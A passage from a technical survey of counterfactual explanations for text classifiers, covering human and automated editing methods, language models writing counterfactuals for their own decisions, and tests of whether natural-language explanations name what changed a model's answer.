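Distance is the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace (the word-level Levenshtein distance), divided by the number of words in the original. Three changes to a 15-word text give a distance of 0.20. The fluency column follows Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. They hide each word in turn, measure how badly a language model predicts it, and divide the average error for the edited text by the average error for the original. A ratio near 1 means the edited text reads about as naturally as the original. Other researchers report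 perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds the text easier to predict.

All of the four edits except the first are valid. "The acting is refund" changes the label, but either its fluency score or a confidence threshold of 0.6 for the new label would exclude it. Of the remaining two edits, the change of rating is closer to the original, so a method that minimises distance would return it. This edit correctly describes the classifier's behaviour, although it contains nothing about the film. The flip rate is the percentage of reviews for which a method returns a valid edit, so a method that does this for 92 reviews out of 100 has a flip rate of 92 per cent.

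### Edits by people

People wrote the first counterfactual versions. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) builds on work in which Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite texts so that the correct label changed. Researchers add such rewrites to a classifier's training data and call the result counterfactually augmented data. Gardner and colleagues had experts make similar small edits to test examples, creating contrast sets, which show whether a classifier responds to changes that matter. On these sets, classifiers' accuracy fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points.

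A classifier's accuracy on edited texts can depend heavily on its training data. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) trained a classifier on ordinary film reviews, and it labelled 50.1 per cent of human-edited reviews correctly, no better than guessing. Adding human-edited reviews to the training data raised accuracy on the edited reviews to 91.3 per cent.

These edits change the label a person would give, but a counterfactual explanation has to change the label the target model gives. A human edit therefore explains the model's decision only if the model's label changes too. If it doesn't, the edit has exposed a mistake by the model, which is useful to a developer.

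Human editing is also slow, taking four to five minutes per text in Kaushik and colleagues' work, and people overlook possible edits. Wu and colleagues note that people readily change "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for kids" but may miss "It is great for no one". *AutoCAD* (2022) warns that editors keep making the same few kinds of change, so their rewrites can strengthen misleading patterns in the data or introduce new ones.

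### Masking and refilling

MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, automates the search using the target model and an editor. The editor is a version of Google's language model T5 that learns to fill gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label.

To train the editor, MiCE uses gradients to measure how strongly the target model's output responds to each word, then masks the 20 to 55 per cent of words with the largest values. The editor receives the remaining text with either the correct label or the target model's predicted label in front, and learns to restore the missing words.

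To explain a decision, MiCE puts the opposite label in front of the masked text, and the editor writes 15 versions of the missing words. The target model then classifies each version. MiCE uses a binary search to adjust how much of the text to mask, masking less if any version changes the decision and more if none does. If no version has changed the decision after four steps, MiCE starts another round from the three most promising edits, up to three rounds in total.

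On IMDb film reviews, MiCE reached a flip rate of 100 per cent and changed 17 per cent of the words on average. On newsgroup posts sorted by topic, it reached 99 per cent and changed 26 per cent. On multiple-choice reading questions, where it edited the passage, it reached 92 per cent and changed 33 per cent. Choosing the masked words at random instead of by gradient raised the share of changed words on film reviews to 26 per cent. Leaving out the labels in both training and search raised it to 37 per cent. The search took about 15 seconds per film review, since each round after the first requires up to 180 new texts.

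Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE with the human edits in Gardner and colleagues' contrast set, using the 76 film reviews where the human edit had changed the classifier's decision. People had changed 15 per cent of the words and MiCE changed 18 per cent, but MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the words that people had changed. A review evidently has several small counterfactuals, and the one a person writes may not best reveal how the classifier works.

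### Steering the kind of edit

Polyjuice lets the user choose what kind of change to make. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on pairs of similar sentences, each labelled with one of eight types of edit. The types include negation, a change of quantity, the replacement of a single word, and the insertion or deletion of a phrase. The user can name a type, mark the place to change with a blank, or leave both choices to Polyjuice. Crowd workers judged 76 to 86 per cent of the results fluent, depending on the dataset.

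Polyjuice writes its edits without using the target model. A program then selects the edits that change the target model's output most, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. This makes Polyjuice inefficient for producing a single counterfactual explanation, but good for exploring how a model responds to a certain kind of change.

Wu and colleagues studied a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They took 895 pairs that the model had correctly labelled neutral and negated the hypotheses. Adding "not" changed the model's label to contradiction in about 43 per cent of cases, while replacing an opening word such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so in 93 per cent. In one example, the premise describes a woman holding a baby by a window. "No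 woman is looking out the window" does not contradict it, but the model labelled it a contradiction. They needed many edited sentences to show how widespread this pattern was.

Wu and colleagues also used Polyjuice to find gaps in people's understanding of a model. Thirteen graduate students saw the model's decision on whether two questions meant the same thing, along with SHAP scores for the words. They wrote their own edits to explore the model, then predicted its answers to new edits that the researchers had selected because they contradicted the SHAP scores. The students were wrong 45 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. In one case, changing "friend" to "woman" in "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" reversed the decision, although SHAP had given "friend" a low score. The students had mostly edited the words with the highest scores, which may be why such cases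 surprised them.

### Prompting a language model

A language model that follows instructions needs no special training to edit a text. *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts. The first gives the model a text with its label and asks which general features, such as tone, led to the label. The second asks which words express those features. The third asks for a new version that changes as few of those words as possible and gets a different label.

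With GPT-4, this changed the label of 98 per cent of film reviews, 85 per cent of news articles sorted by topic and 70 per cent of inference pairs. The edits to the film reviews were large, with an average distance from the original of 0.415, compared with 0.173 for MiCE, though on a different classifier and sample. The preparatory prompts mattered more for weaker models. GPT-3.5 changed the label of 86 per cent of film reviews with all three prompts and 59 per cent with only the last. Nguyen and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2024. Language models wrote fluent counterfactuals but had trouble keeping the changes small, and they did worse on inference than on film reviews.

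Later methods differ mainly in the information about the classifier that they give the language model. FIZLE, which the same group introduced in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), provides only the classifier's predicted label and the target label. CGG (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also lists the quarter of the words that matter most to the classifier. FitCF uses the classifier to select edits that change the label, then includes them as examples in later prompts, according to Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

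Wang and colleagues' iFlip, published in January 2026, has the best recent results. A language model edits the text, and the classifier labels the result. If the label has not changed, the language model gets feedback and tries again, stopping once the label changes. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words, the language model's own criticism of its edit, or a combination.

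The table gives flip rates in per cent for a BERT classifier. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote all the edits. The figures in brackets show how similar in meaning the edited text was to the original, out of a maximum of 1. In the Causal What-Ifs method, the language model revises its edit several times without outside feedback.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Inference (premise edited) | Inference (hypothesis edited) |
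|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4 (0.87) | 41.6 (0.71) | 40.2 (0.90) | 53.4 (0.93) |
| CGG | 88.7 (0.87) | 52.6 (0.69) | 30.7 (0.85) | 27.1 (0.94) |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2 (0.79) | 63.6 (0.46) | 37.2 (0.82) | 42.0 (0.90) |
| iFlip, written criticism | 99.6 (0.90) | 90.0 (0.53) | 56.6 (0.82) | 68.0 (0.86) |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 100.0 (0.90) | 97.5 (0.46) | 59.2 (0.86) | 60.2 (0.93) |

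Film reviews are no longer a serious test, since MiCE had already reached a flip rate of 100 per cent on them in 2020. The news result is less impressive than its flip rate suggests. At a similarity of 0.46, the language model has rewritten much of the article, and a reader can't tell which changes switched its classification from sport to business.

Inference pairs remain difficult to edit. Kalyvas and colleagues, who had models edit inputs to explain their own answers, observed that swapping a few emotional words often flips the answer for a film review, while an inference pair usually needs a change to the people, actions or relations it describes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the highest flip rates for inference were 66 per cent for edited premises and 83 per cent for edited hypotheses. OLMo2-7B, the smallest of the three editors, achieved both, so a larger model would not necessarily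 do better.

Most of iFlip's advantage seems to come from making repeated attempts and using the classifier to decide when to stop. With OLMo2-7B as editor, iFlip still reached 74 per cent on news when Wang and colleagues removed the feedback and kept only the classifier's stopping decision. Causal What-Ifs reached 40 per cent with the same editor. Feedback that pointed to random words gave 79 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for words chosen with SHAP. On edited premises, random words did better than any real feedback. For someone with a limited budget, running the target model after every edit is therefore a higher priority than elaborate feedback.

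Wang and colleagues also asked three people to rate edits of ten news articles. Their overall satisfaction averaged 5.1 out of 6 for iFlip, compared with 2.9 for FIZLE and 2.7 for CGG. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, and the raters did not have to predict what the classifier would do.

### Changing a whole concept

Sometimes the question is how much a whole topic matters, such as the quality of service in a restaurant review. Suppose a model predicts three stars for "The food was excellent but the waiter ignored us". An editor changes the second half to "and the waiter looked after us", and the prediction rises to five. For this review, the effect of the service is two stars:

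effect = *f*(review with good service) − *f*(review with bad service)

The average effect over many reviews estimates how strongly service influences the model in general. Such an edit measures the size of an effect, so it does not have to change a label.

Comparing existing reviews would give a different answer. Restaurants with good service tend to have good food too, so reviews that praise the service get higher predictions partly because they also praise the food. Editing only what a review says about the service separates its effect from that of the food.

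Abraham and colleagues built the CEBaB dataset in 2022. People rewrote restaurant reviews to change what each review said about one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping the rest the same. The difference between a model's outputs on the two versions measures the effect of the change. Researchers can then test an explanation method by having it estimate this effect without the human rewrite and comparing the estimate with the measured value.

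In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat and colleagues (2023) replaced the human writers with a language model, which they instructed to change one concept and preserve the others. This gave good estimates but required a slow and costly model call for every explanation. Their cheaper alternative uses an existing review in place of the rewritten one. It uses the language model's edits only to train a measure of similarity, which then finds a review that differs in service but matches in the other aspects.

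Some concepts are hard to change while keeping a text believable. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, change the concept in the numerical representation that the classifier computes from the original text, instead of writing a new text. They tested this against the classifier's predictions on explicitly edited texts. But a customer can't read an altered list of numbers, so the method is better suited to researchers who want to measure an effect than to people who want a reason.

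### When a changed label misleads

A valid edit often changes more than it needs to. Wang and colleagues found that language models given a list of important words also changed other words, often rephrasing entire sentences. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE does not guarantee that every part of its edit is necessary. Checking every combination of changes is impractical, because an edit to 40 words, typical for MiCE on a film review, has about a trillion subsets. A faster check undoes one phrase at a time, as Growing Spheres does with the features of a table, and keeps the original wording wherever the model still gives the new label. The restored phrases still have to fit the sentence, which is why the third edit in the table above deleted "but".

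An editor's changes may also reflect its own reading of the label instead of the target model's. In an example Ross and colleagues give from the reading questions, a man called Mark goes up once in his friend George's small plane and afterwards thanks him for "those two trips", joking that they were his first and his last. Asked how often Mark went up, the target model chose "twice". An editor who understood the joke and had to make the answer "only once" would change nothing, because the passage already supports that answer. MiCE, which relied on the target model's responses, located the misunderstanding by changing "trips" to "tricks", along with a few words of the joke, after which the model chose "only once".

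Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, on which a sensible reader would agree with the classifier. Their flip rates are therefore little evidence of how well prompting explains the classifier's mistakes, which are the decisions people are most likely to question. A fairer test would include wrongly labelled texts and report their flip rate separately.

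Finally, an edit can change the label by altering something that a reader would not accept as a reason for it. One IMDb review praised a film's "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with 7/10. MiCE left all the praise in place but changed the rating to 4/10, and the classifier labelled the review negative. Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that had each changed no more than 5 per cent of a review. When the aim was a negative label, MiCE removed terms such as "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than their frequency would predict.

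This edit, like the two extra pets in Freiesleben's loan example, accurately reflects how the classifier behaves, since the classifier may ignore the review's text whenever a score is present. Someone who wants to know which opinions in the review matter can hold the rating fixed, as a bank holds age fixed, and search again for an edit that changes the classification. If the classification changes only after most of the praise is rewritten, the classifier uses the text but gives the rating far more weight.

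## Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

When the classifier is a language model, it can also serve as the editor that changes the input. A lender could show it an application it refused and ask what would have to be different for it to approve the loan. The reply is a self-generated counterfactual, a changed input that the target model writes to explain its own decision. This method takes one extra prompt and no search.

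The usual test of such counterfactuals comes from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). In the paper's example, Meta's Llama 2 70B reads a résumé and answers that the candidate is not a good fit for a senior software engineering job. The user asks for an edit of at most five words that would make it answer yes, and the model changes a biology degree to one in computer science. The user then opens a new chat and asks the original question about the edited résumé. This time the model answers yes, so the counterfactual is valid.

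The new chat matters because a language model's answer depends on everything in its context window, the text it takes into account when it replies. The first chat includes a request for a résumé that would get a yes, and the model might answer yes for that reason alone. Telling it to disregard the earlier text is not enough. Christian and Mazor (2026) found this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, which used yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 descriptions with and without the person's race and gender, and measured the logarithm of the odds of a yes. On this scale, a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Including race and gender moved the answer by 3.85 on average. When the model saw the full description, then the redacted one with an instruction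 to imagine it had never seen the first, its answers differed by 7.25 from those it gave when it saw only the redacted text. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding differences were 1.34 and 3.81.

Madsen and colleagues tested five open models on four tasks. Llama 2 and Mistral reliably produced valid counterfactuals only for film reviews, and Falcon did not do so for any task. Rewording the request made little difference. The researchers used only inputs that the models had classified correctly, because their prompt asked for the opposite of the true label. A model that had mistaken a positive review for a negative one would have been asked to make it negative, and could have passed without changing a word. Asking for the opposite of the model's own answer instead allows the test to include misclassified inputs. *Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three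 classification tasks and likewise found that a model's counterfactual did not always change its answer.

Passing this test shows only that a counterfactual is valid, though Madsen and colleagues call such a counterfactual faithful. If the model had replaced the whole résumé with an experienced engineer's, it would probably have answered yes too, and the candidate would have learned nothing about why it rejected her. A useful test also has to measure whether the model changed more than it needed to.

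### Measuring the overshoot

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses tables small enough to test every row, because a text has too many possible edits to try them all. Its house table has four features: floor area from 500 to 10,000 square feet in steps of 500, one to five bedrooms, one to four bathrooms and one to four floors. A template turns each of the 1,600 possible houses into a short description, and the model predicts whether the house costs more than $1.5 million. The 1,600 answers show exactly where the model's decision boundary lies. They don't have to match real prices, because the counterfactuals are meant to explain the model's answers.

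The second table has 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the model uses each to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The third has 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, which the model uses to predict heart disease.

Mayne and colleagues measure distance with the Gower formula, which divides the change in each numerical feature by that feature's range and averages the results over all features. If *x* is the original input, *x*′ the model's counterfactual and *x*\* the nearest valid one, then

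excess distance = *d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *x*\*)

An excess distance of 0 means that the counterfactual is minimal, and the largest possible distance between two rows is 1.

Suppose a model says that a house with 2,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor costs less than $1.5 million. Its other answers show that the nearest house it puts above that price has 4,000 square feet and is otherwise the same. The ranges of the four features are 9,500, 4, 3 and 3, so the distance to this house is

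(2,000/9,500 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.05

Asked for a counterfactual, the model proposes 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. The distance is now

(8,000/9,500 + 2/4 + 2/3 + 3/3) / 4 = 0.75

The excess distance is 0.70. The counterfactual is valid, but it shows only that the model classifies the largest house in the table as expensive. If the model had proposed changing only the size, to 2,500 square feet, the distance would have been 0.01, but the answer would have stayed the same. Mayne and colleagues count such a counterfactual as invalid and leave it out of the average excess distance.

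The researchers tested seven models with two prompts. In the free prompt, they asked for a revised input that would have led the model to give the other answer. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained the Gower formula. With the free prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 produced a valid counterfactual for every row of all three tables. The seven models' average flip rate on the income table was 97 per cent with the free prompt. With the minimal prompt, it fell to 36 per cent, and the averages for houses and heart disease were 20 and 27 per cent.

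The table shows how far valid counterfactuals overshot with the free prompt, and how often the minimal prompt produced a valid one.

| Model | Excess, income | Excess, houses | Excess, heart | Flip rate, income (%) | Flip rate, houses (%) | Flip rate, heart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 50.0 | 14.8 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 15.2 | 10.3 | 25.3 |
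| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 10.3 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 67.1 | 18.4 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 51.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| o3 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 49.6 | 40.3 | 31.8 |

With the free prompt, o3 overshot further than any other model on all three tables. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one above $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the table 46 per cent of the time. With the minimal prompt, its valid counterfactuals had an average excess distance of about 0.02. This average excludes more than half of its attempts, which were invalid, and tiny edits mostly succeed when the original input is already close to the boundary. Counting all attempts, the models found the nearest counterfactual 3 per cent of the time with the free prompt and 15 per cent with the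 minimal one.

Either kind of failure would hurt a loan applicant. Advice based on the free prompt would probably get her the loan, but it might be to double her income when a small raise would be enough. Advice based on the minimal prompt would sound more achievable, but in most cases she would be refused again after following it.

### Why the models miss the boundary

An unstable boundary does not seem to explain most of the models' invalid counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings, with some randomness in its answers. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91 per cent of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

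They also tried twenty wordings of each request for a counterfactual, and none produced results that were both valid and minimal. Nor did it help to measure distance differently. With three other distances, including one based on similarity of meaning, the minimal prompt gave Llama a flip rate of 12 or 13 per cent, compared with 15 for Gower. (The paper presents these as results for houses, but its Gower figures match those for income.)

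Some of the models had trouble with the arithmetic. When they had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one, the models without special training in reasoning were right 58 to 72 per cent of the time. The two DeepSeek models were right about 99 per cent of the time and o3 made no mistakes, but all three usually failed to find the nearest counterfactual.

To find a minimal counterfactual without running itself again, a model has to predict its own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 70B had written about houses and found no attempt to do this; the model reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general. They then gave it a six-step procedure that included proposing a house, predicting its own answer and adjusting the house, repeated for at least five candidates. The flip rate rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, and the excess distance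 rose too. In one chain of thought, the model considered a house of 10,000 square feet with five bedrooms and four bathrooms, and predicted that removing 500 square feet would bring it below $1.5 million. Chains of thought may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the low flip rate is consistent with what these show.

Models have some ability to predict their own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did fairly well at predicting their answers to hypothetical prompts. But when two rules applied equally well to a case, the models tested could barely predict which one they would follow. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate context, so the ability may be undeveloped. A model can also give useful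 information about its behaviour without knowing exactly where its decision boundary lies, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations help predict what models will answer.

### Larger models and ordinary texts

The results look much better for texts. In September 2026, Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on film reviews and inference pairs. They compared three ways of asking. The plain prompt gave the model the text and its label and asked for a minimal edit that would reverse the label. The same-chat version made the request after the model's own answer, in the same conversation. The words-first version asked the model to list the words responsible for the label and then change as few of them as possible. In all three, the model classified the edited text separately.

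The table gives the flip rates of the Qwen models in per cent.

| Parameters | Reviews, plain | Reviews, same chat | Reviews, words first | Inference, plain | Inference, same chat | Inference, words first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 16.6 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 52.8 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| 3 billion | 21.6 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 71.9 |
| 7 billion | 64.8 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
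| 14 billion | 80.9 | 85.9 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 83.8 |
| 32 billion | 92.0 | 93.5 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 90.3 |
| 72 billion | 94.0 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 92.0 |

Across both families, the flip rate rose by an average of about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, but the gains shrank at larger sizes. Llama's flip rate on reviews with the plain prompt rose from 3 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 80 per cent at 8 billion, then only to 82 per cent at 70 billion. A steady 12 points per doubling would have added 37 points between 8 and 70 billion.

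Model size also made little difference in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a study of how compressing models affects their explanations. Uncompressed Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had flip rates of 65, 67 and 64 per cent on inference pairs. As in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues, the models first picked out important words, but the task had three possible labels instead of only yes or no.

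The words-first prompt made the edits look more like a person's. Kalyvas and colleagues measured what share of each model's edits fell within passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. On film reviews, switching the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters from the plain prompt to the words-first prompt raised this share from 43 to 60 per cent but lowered the flip rate from 92 to 82 per cent. They conclude that the words-first prompt makes counterfactuals less faithful. Their figures support this for the three largest Qwen models, but across all models and both tasks, the average flip rate was 63 per cent for the words-first prompt, 62 for the plain prompt and 65 for the same-chat version. Even so, someone who chose a prompt because its edits looked sensible could get more invalid counterfactuals.

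A high flip rate in this test is also weak evidence that a model knows its own behaviour. The plain prompt did not tell the model that it was the classifier. A model that knows which words people find positive can rewrite a negative review so that almost any competent classifier, including itself, labels it positive. Madsen and colleagues had noted that a model could pass their test by imitating people both when it classifies and when it edits. To distinguish self-knowledge from general knowledge of how people judge reviews, researchers would have to compare a model's counterfactuals for itself with those that an equally capable model writes for it. Kalyvas and colleagues did not make this comparison.

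### How far the two studies agree

With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 70B changed its own answer on 82 per cent of the film reviews in Kalyvas and colleagues' study. With Mayne and colleagues' minimal prompt, Llama 3.3 70B did so only 10 to 25 per cent of the time. The two models are very similar, so the gap must come mostly from differences in the tasks and in the meaning of "minimal" in each study.

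Mayne and colleagues define a minimal counterfactual as one just across the boundary, and their prompt told the models to aim there. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal changes, but measured how much of the original text survived. The example printed with their plain prompt turns "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This replaces or deletes seven of the eleven words and makes a clearly negative review clearly positive. The words-first example changes only three words, but the result is just as positive. It is unknown whether changing one word would have been enough, so Kalyvas and colleagues cannot report an excess distance. Their plain prompt therefore resembles Mayne and colleagues' free prompt more than the minimal one. Large models nearly always succeeded with both the plain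 and free prompts.

The tasks also require different knowledge. A model needs only general knowledge of English to reverse the sentiment of a film review, but that knowledge isn't enough to predict whether it will start classifying a house as expensive at 3,500 or 4,000 square feet.

Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models did better, but most of the improvement came below 27 billion parameters, the size of the smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested. This may be why Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. Neither study gives much reason to expect that a larger model will locate its boundary precisely.

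### Newer models

The strongest models in these studies, o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all date from the first half of 2025. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, September 2026) tested six models, including some newer open ones, on 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a specified different answer correct, and then answer the changed question. In one success, a model doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of heparin, a blood thinner. In one failure, a model changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman, but its answer stayed the same.

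Only 228 of the 900 attempts, or 25 per cent, met all the conditions. MiniMax M2.5 also scored 25 per cent and GLM-4.7 Flash 11 per cent, while MedGemma 27B, a medical model, reached 63 per cent. A DeepSeek model answered 82 per cent of the original questions correctly but produced acceptable counterfactuals for only 10 per cent.

More than half of the failures left the answer unchanged, and another quarter changed it but altered too much of the case. Counting the second group as valid would raise the overall flip rate to 45 per cent. The test was harder than the others because the researchers always chose the first alternative answer as the target, and there may be no small change that leads to it. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, judged how realistic most of the changes were, including most of its own. MedGemma judged the rest, and no clinician checked either model's judgements.

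These results do not show how well today's frontier models would do. Users can test a model by running it on each of its counterfactuals in a new context, and can use the results to improve the counterfactuals. In the house example, a program could start from the oversized house and restore the original number of floors, bathrooms and bedrooms one at a time, checking after each step that the answer is still "above $1.5 million". It could then repeatedly halve the range of possible floor areas until it reached 4,000 square feet. This takes seven queries instead of the 1,600 needed for the whole table, but with other inputs the search might miss the nearest counterfactual.

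Having a program run these checks is safer than leaving them to the model. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 a tool for questioning a fresh copy of itself. When they asked what it would have decided without knowing a person's race and gender, it used the tool only 35 per cent of the time, and in 18 per cent of those calls it revealed the person's gender through a pronoun.

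## Checking whether a text explanation names what changed the answer

A lender can test a counterfactual that a language model wrote by running the model on it, but can't do this with a reason given in ordinary language. If the model refuses an applicant and explains that her job is insecure, the lender would have to know the model's actual reasons to check this, and *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that these are usually unknown. Researchers instead edit one thing in the input and run the model again. If the answer changes, the edit helped to cause the new answer, and a faithful explanation of that answer should mention it.

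### Inserted words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduce a new reason for a model's answer by inserting at most a few words into the input. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model's answer was "neutral", and its explanation was "Not all men are tall." When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", and the explanation was "A man is not a tall person." They count this explanation as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue", the only word added.

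They trained small language models to give answers and explain them on three tasks. For each input, they tried 16 insertions from an editor similar to MiCE and 16 insertions of random adjectives and adverbs. The ranges in the table cover four ways of training the models.

| Task | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer (%) | Of these, explanation omits the insertion (%) | Omissions as a share of all inputs (%) |
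|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 61–67 | 49–58 | 31–37 |
| Common-sense questions | 57–67 | 82–88 | 49–59 |
| Finding the nonsensical sentence | 58–63 | 74–84 | 43–52 |

Atanasova and colleagues were searching for failures, and more insertions might have found more of them, so the last column does not estimate how many explanations are unfaithful in general.

Atanasova and colleagues also tried the reverse, building a new input from the explanation. One model had explained a neutral answer with "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the first implies the second, so the reason it had given did not lead to its original answer. This test depends on explanations that follow a fixed pattern. They could build such inputs for at most 45 per cent of the inference pairs and for none of the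 common-sense questions.

### Correlating mentions with effects

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of the insertion test. First, an explanation that copies out the whole input always passes, because it contains the inserted word, but it gives no clue to which words mattered. Second, the test counts a word as a cause only if inserting it changes the answer. A word that moves the probability of an answer from 49 to 51 per cent therefore counts, while one that moves it from 1 to 49 per cent does not, although its effect is far larger.

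They therefore measure how far the insertion shifts all the answer probabilities:

*I* = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

Here *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after the insertion. The result, called the total variation distance, runs from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny". Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the premise shifted Llama 2 70B's answer probabilities by 0.7, and its new explanation was that the horses "are joyous, so they are not scrawny".

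For each insertion *i*, *M*ᵢ is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it does not. The score is the correlation between effect and mention over many insertions:

score = Σ(*I*ᵢ − *Ī*)(*M*ᵢ − *M̄*) / √(Σ(*I*ᵢ − *Ī*)² · Σ(*M*ᵢ − *M̄*)²)

*Ī* and *M̄* are the averages. The score is 1 at best, and about 0 if mentions have nothing to do with effects.

Suppose a model reads "The applicant has a job at a bakery and one debt". It gives a probability of 0.70 to approving her, 0.20 to referring her to a loan officer and 0.10 to refusing her. The table shows invented results for four inserted words, and which of those words appear in each of four styles of explanation.

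| Inserted word | Approve | Refer | Refuse | Shift | Brief | Selective | Wordy | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "temporary" (job) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "overdue" (debt) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "small" (bakery) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | no | no | no | yes |
| "local" (bakery) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | no | no | yes | yes |

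Only "temporary" and "overdue" change the answer, so every style except the brief one passes the insertion test. The correlations rank the styles differently. For the brief style, the average shift is 0.30 and the average mention is 0.25. The numerator is 0.30 and the denominator is 0.44, which gives a score of 0.68. The selective style scores 0.98. The wordy style scores 0.45 because it mentions "local", which had no effect. The full copy has no score because its mentions never vary.

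The two measures also disagreed on real data. When Llama 2 70B explained its answers to common-sense questions, it left out only 24 per cent of the words that had changed an answer, the best result of the three tasks. But the correlation was 0.08, the worst of the three. The explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they were only slightly more likely to mention a word that had changed an answer than one that had not. On inference pairs, the model left out 29 per cent of the words that had changed an answer, but the correlation was 0.41.

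### Explanation length and model size

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) applied these measures to 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They asked many of the models for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They found that the correlation favours short explanations, because random insertions seldom change an answer. Only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer on the task of finding the nonsensical sentence.

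The effect is easy to calculate if *M* and *I* are both yes-or-no values. In an example with 1,000 insertions, 14 change the answer. Short explanations mention 50 per cent of the words that change the answer and 5 per cent of the others, while long ones mention 90 per cent and 45 per cent. The gap is 45 percentage points in both cases, but the correlation is 0.23 for the short explanations and 0.11 for the long ones. If half of the insertions had changed the answer, the correlations would have been 0.50 and 0.48. A model's score therefore depends partly on which words the tester inserts.

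To avoid this, they treat each explanation as a guess about whether the inserted word mattered. They plot the share of important words mentioned against the share of unimportant words mentioned, with one point for each length of explanation. The score is the area under this curve. A score of 0.5 means that mentioning a word doesn't help predict whether it mattered, and 1 is perfect. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. More accurate models also did better on every measure the researchers tried.

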